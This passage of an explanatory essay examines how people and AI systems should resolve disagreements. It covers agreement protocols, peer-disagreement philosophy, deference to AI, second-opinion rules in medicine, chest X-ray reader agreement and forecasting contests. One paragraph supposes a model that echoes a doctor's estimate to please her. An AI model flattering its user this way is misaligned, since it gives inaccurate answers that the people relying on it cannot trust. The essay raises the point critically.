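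*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar limit without assuming a common prior. In its example, a doctor and a model discuss a new case each day. They take turns giving a probability of disease until their numbers are close enough, and then they learn the outcome. Both must meet a condition called conversation calibration, but neither has to be perfectly rational. On the days when the doctor says 70% and the model replies 40%, for instance, the disease must be present 40% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's replies to the model.

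Under this condition, every large change in the estimate reduces the average error. On those days, the average squared error of the doctor's 70% is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33. For the model's 40%, it is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The drop of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 difference between their estimates. A reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε therefore cuts the average squared error on the days it is given by more than ε². If every round had such replies on more than a share δ of all days, each round would cut the average error over all days by more than ε²δ. That error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can't go on for more than 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

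With ε and δ both at 0.1, the doctor and the model come within 10 percentage points of each other in at most 1,000 rounds on at least 90% of days. No doctor would go through 1,000 rounds, but this is an upper limit, and the two parties in the pipe example needed only four announcements. On the days when the doctor and the model agree, their final estimates are also more accurate on average than their initial ones.

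A developer can add a program to any existing model so that it approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to. The doctor may be badly calibrated, and nobody can correct her in the same way. A model that defers to the doctor to please her would also fail the condition. If it answered 70% whenever she did, they would agree at once, but the disease might be present on only 40% of those days. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, so it suits a clinic better than an engineer assessing a single bridge.

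Collina and colleagues also describe a version for a doctor who would rather not give numbers. She names the treatment she prefers, the model outputs the one it calculates to be best, and they stop when each rates the other's choice as nearly as good as its own. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 at the same settings. But the model has to use the doctor's valuation of the outcomes, so the method can't resolve a difference in values.

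In Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the parties also start with different priors, but the cost is much higher. For two parties and one task, the number of messages grows with

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible situations. With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But 30 separate yes-or-no facts make over a billion possible situations, so D soon becomes the larger term. Nayebi's proof has the parties use their messages to find a common prior. It therefore doesn't contradict the pipe example, in which both kept the priors they had.

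Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that each party knows what the other would have observed in every possible situation. The engineer may know this about a pipe sensor but can't know it about a language model trained on a large part of the internet. The amount of calculation is another obstacle, because even Aaronson's procedure for parties with limited computing power has a running time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1.

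### Peers who disagree

Since real people and models rarely meet these conditions, they need another way to decide who should change their mind. Philosophers have mostly discussed this for epistemic peers, two people who are equally likely to be right about the question. According to the equal-weight view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. If they have been equally good at such sums in the past, each should think $45 about as likely as $43.

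Defenders of the steadfast view think it can be reasonable to keep one's opinion. Suppose the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly. Thomas Kelly, an early defender of the view, argued that the figures on the bill then support $43, and that the other friend's mistake doesn't change that. But the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure, and advice to trust correct reasoning doesn't help two people who can't tell which of them reasoned correctly.

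The equal-weight view also needs an exception for absurd answers, which Christensen accepts. If one friend said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably stop treating them as a peer on this occasion. Likewise, an engineer could dismiss a system that gave a bridge a 140% chance of collapse, however good its record.

The idea of a peer is harder to apply to a machine. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, observe that the usual signs of a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly carry over to AI systems. But a person's success rate can still be compared with a system's. Suppose the engineer is right about 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question and the system about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the system is right on 18% of the questions and only the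 engineer on 8%, so the system is right in 69% of their disagreements. If the engineer knows nothing else, she should switch to the system's answer, but with 69% confidence instead of 90%.

### Should the machine's verdict replace her own reasons?

Some philosophers would tell the engineer to leave out her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski holds that when we recognize someone as an authority on a subject, their judgment should replace our own reasons, not be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the same view about machines "AI preemptionism". The main argument for it is the track record. The engineer is right in 69 of 100 disagreements if she always sides with the system, but in only 50 if she sides with herself in a randomly chosen half of them.

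Lange doesn't find this convincing. An authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows, and users may wrongly assume that an accurate AI system has already taken their reasons into account. A person who depends on AI systems for most of her information may have no independent way to notice when they mislead her. If she drops her own reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict, she has nothing left to check it with. Experts who keep deferring may eventually lose the skill to notice errors.

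Lange proposes that the machine's output should count as one strong reason among others. In practice, the person defers to a system with a proven record unless one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the area in which somebody has tested the system
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it
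- the person has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider

When none of these applies, Lange's rule gives the same answer as preemptionism. The two differ mainly over the last condition, and whether it helps depends on how well people can judge when it applies. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the system is right 69 times and the engineer 31 times. Suppose that in 20 of them she watched the repair crew at work, which the system has no record of, and that she is right in 18 of those. If she trusts herself in those 20 and the system in the other 80, she will be right 85 times. But if she believes she has special knowledge in 50 of the cases and is right in only 20 of them, she will be right 59 times in all, compared with 69 if she had deferred every time.

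Preemptionists could reply that most people are more like the second engineer. Experiments could test this, and the results may differ between professions. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were poor at telling which of a model's answers were wrong, but they had only its explanations to judge by.

Lange thought that few AI systems in use met the standard for this kind of authority, but thought some narrow medical imaging systems came close. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may belong partly with experts and partly with scientific instruments.

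### Calling in a second doctor

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for medicine. If an autonomous AI system's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's initial one, another doctor must give a second opinion. According to Pozzi and colleagues, the thinking behind the rule is that a doctor and an AI system can't exchange reasons or share responsibility for the decision on equal terms, as two doctors can.

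A second doctor's opinion can greatly change the probability that the first doctor is right. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and all three make independent mistakes. When the first doctor and the system disagree, the probability that she is right is 31%. It rises to 64% if the second doctor agrees with her and falls to 10% if the second doctor agrees with the system. But doctors who trained in the same way may make the same mistakes, which would make the second opinion weaker evidence.

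Pozzi and colleagues test the rule on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker prefers to watch the patient closely without treatment. Treatment for such a clot works only if given promptly, so waiting for a second doctor's opinion could harm the patient. The second doctor might also disagree with both and recommend a third option.

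They also object that the rule applies only when the doctor and the system disagree. The two can agree and both be wrong, and their agreement may stop the doctor from looking further. This objection is strong if the doctor saw the system's answer before forming her own, because her agreement is then weak evidence.

Pozzi and colleagues also criticize the two simpler policies. Doctors who always defer to an AI system disregard what they learned from talking to and examining the patient. Many official guidelines require that a doctor be able to overrule the system but don't specify when she should. Overruling a machine can also cause harm. In 2015, a crash on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, seriously injured five people after someone overruled the ride's computerized safety system.

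They suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, between her plan and PE-TER's. This could be sensible, but a compromise between two treatments can be worse than either. If the clot is harmless, even a short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding without benefit, and if it is dangerous, a short course may not be enough. Dr Parker can move her estimate of the danger halfway towards PE-TER's and still find that one of the original plans is best.

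### Chest X-rays

A second doctor may disagree with the first about as often as an AI system does. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries interpreted chest X-rays, and at least two people read many of the images. On average, two people disagreed about whether a given finding was present 31.8% of the time, an AI model and a person 32.3%, and two AI models 33.8%. The first figure comes from 300 images and the other two from 604 different ones, so the small gaps mean little.

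The averages conceal large differences between findings:

| Finding | Between people | Between AI and people | Between AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing abnormal | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Fluid around the lung | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |

The models agreed with one another on whether an X-ray was normal about as often as people agreed with one another, but the models and the people often disagreed. A hospital that asked a second AI model to settle a dispute between a person and the first model would often get the first model's answer again. But if the dispute was over whether a lung was partly collapsed, the second model would disagree with the first about half the time.

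These rates don't show who was right. They come from three models that are no longer the newest (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5), and they are sensitive to the method. In the full dataset, radiologists agreed more about air around the lung than about any other finding, scoring 0.92 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet on the 300 test images, people disagreed about this finding more often than any other, at a rate of 37.6%.

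Sharma and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between radiologists came from unclear labels. The lowest agreement score, 0.23, was for "Pleural Other", a catch-all for thickening, scarring and other changes to the lining of the lung. The radiologists tended to name the particular change instead of using the label. A better definition might settle such a dispute, but another opinion wouldn't. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) that developers often keep only the majority's label and so lose the record of disagreement, which can be useful evidence on questions that have a right answer.

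### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

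Other contests also suggest rough equality. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, people took only two of the top five places, third and fourth.

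A professional forecaster who disagrees with one of the best bots, without knowing why, therefore has little reason to favour either forecast. Someone with no special skill at forecasting should usually give the bot's forecast more weight than their own. But the right weighting depends on the particular bot and professional. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, and that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

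These records are averages, but a forecaster often knows something about the particular case. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes each side's advantages. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the writer a week, and one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. But some systems can't open web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability. If a forecaster knows that an AI system couldn't open the page her forecast depends on, she should give it the text before she considers its record.

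### Why the cause matters

Even a person and a machine that are equally reliable shouldn't always settle on a probability between their two estimates. Suppose a forecaster and a bot both start with a 50% probability that a strike will happen. She reads a statement from the union and goes down to 20%. The bot reads the company's accounts and goes down to 40%. Since both started at even odds, her estimate implies a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and the bot's implies 2/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying these ratios gives odds of 1 to 6, so both should move to about 14%, which is lower than either estimate. If they had read the same statement and judged it differently, this calculation would count the statement twice, and a figure between 20% and 40% would be more reasonable.

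Averaging also fails when one party has made a mistake or has no concept of what the other is worried about. ChatGPT counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and averaging the two counts would still give a wrong answer. The engineer who put a bridge's chance of collapse at 3% included 2% for scour, while the system's 1% covered only the deck, so their average of 2% isn't a compromise about scour. The system should defer to her about scour, however good its record on decks.

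If the person and the machine have different priors, they can check the records, as with the old pipe. Their track records are most useful when they can't find the cause of their disagreement or have no time to look for it. Those track records should come from similar cases, since a system can do well on X-rays that show pneumonia and badly on normal ones.

Pozzi and colleagues also conclude that the right response depends on the source of the disagreement, and reject any standard procedure for all cases. In their example, PE-TER may have had only the scan and some of the patient's records. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and knows that the patient fears blood thinners after a bad experience with them. If PE-TER had no record that the patient is stable, Dr Parker can add this and see whether the recommendation changes. The two may instead agree on the chances of a dangerous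 clot and of serious bleeding but disagree about which risk is more worth taking. Then neither has a false belief to correct, and Dr Parker should ask the patient which risk they would rather take.
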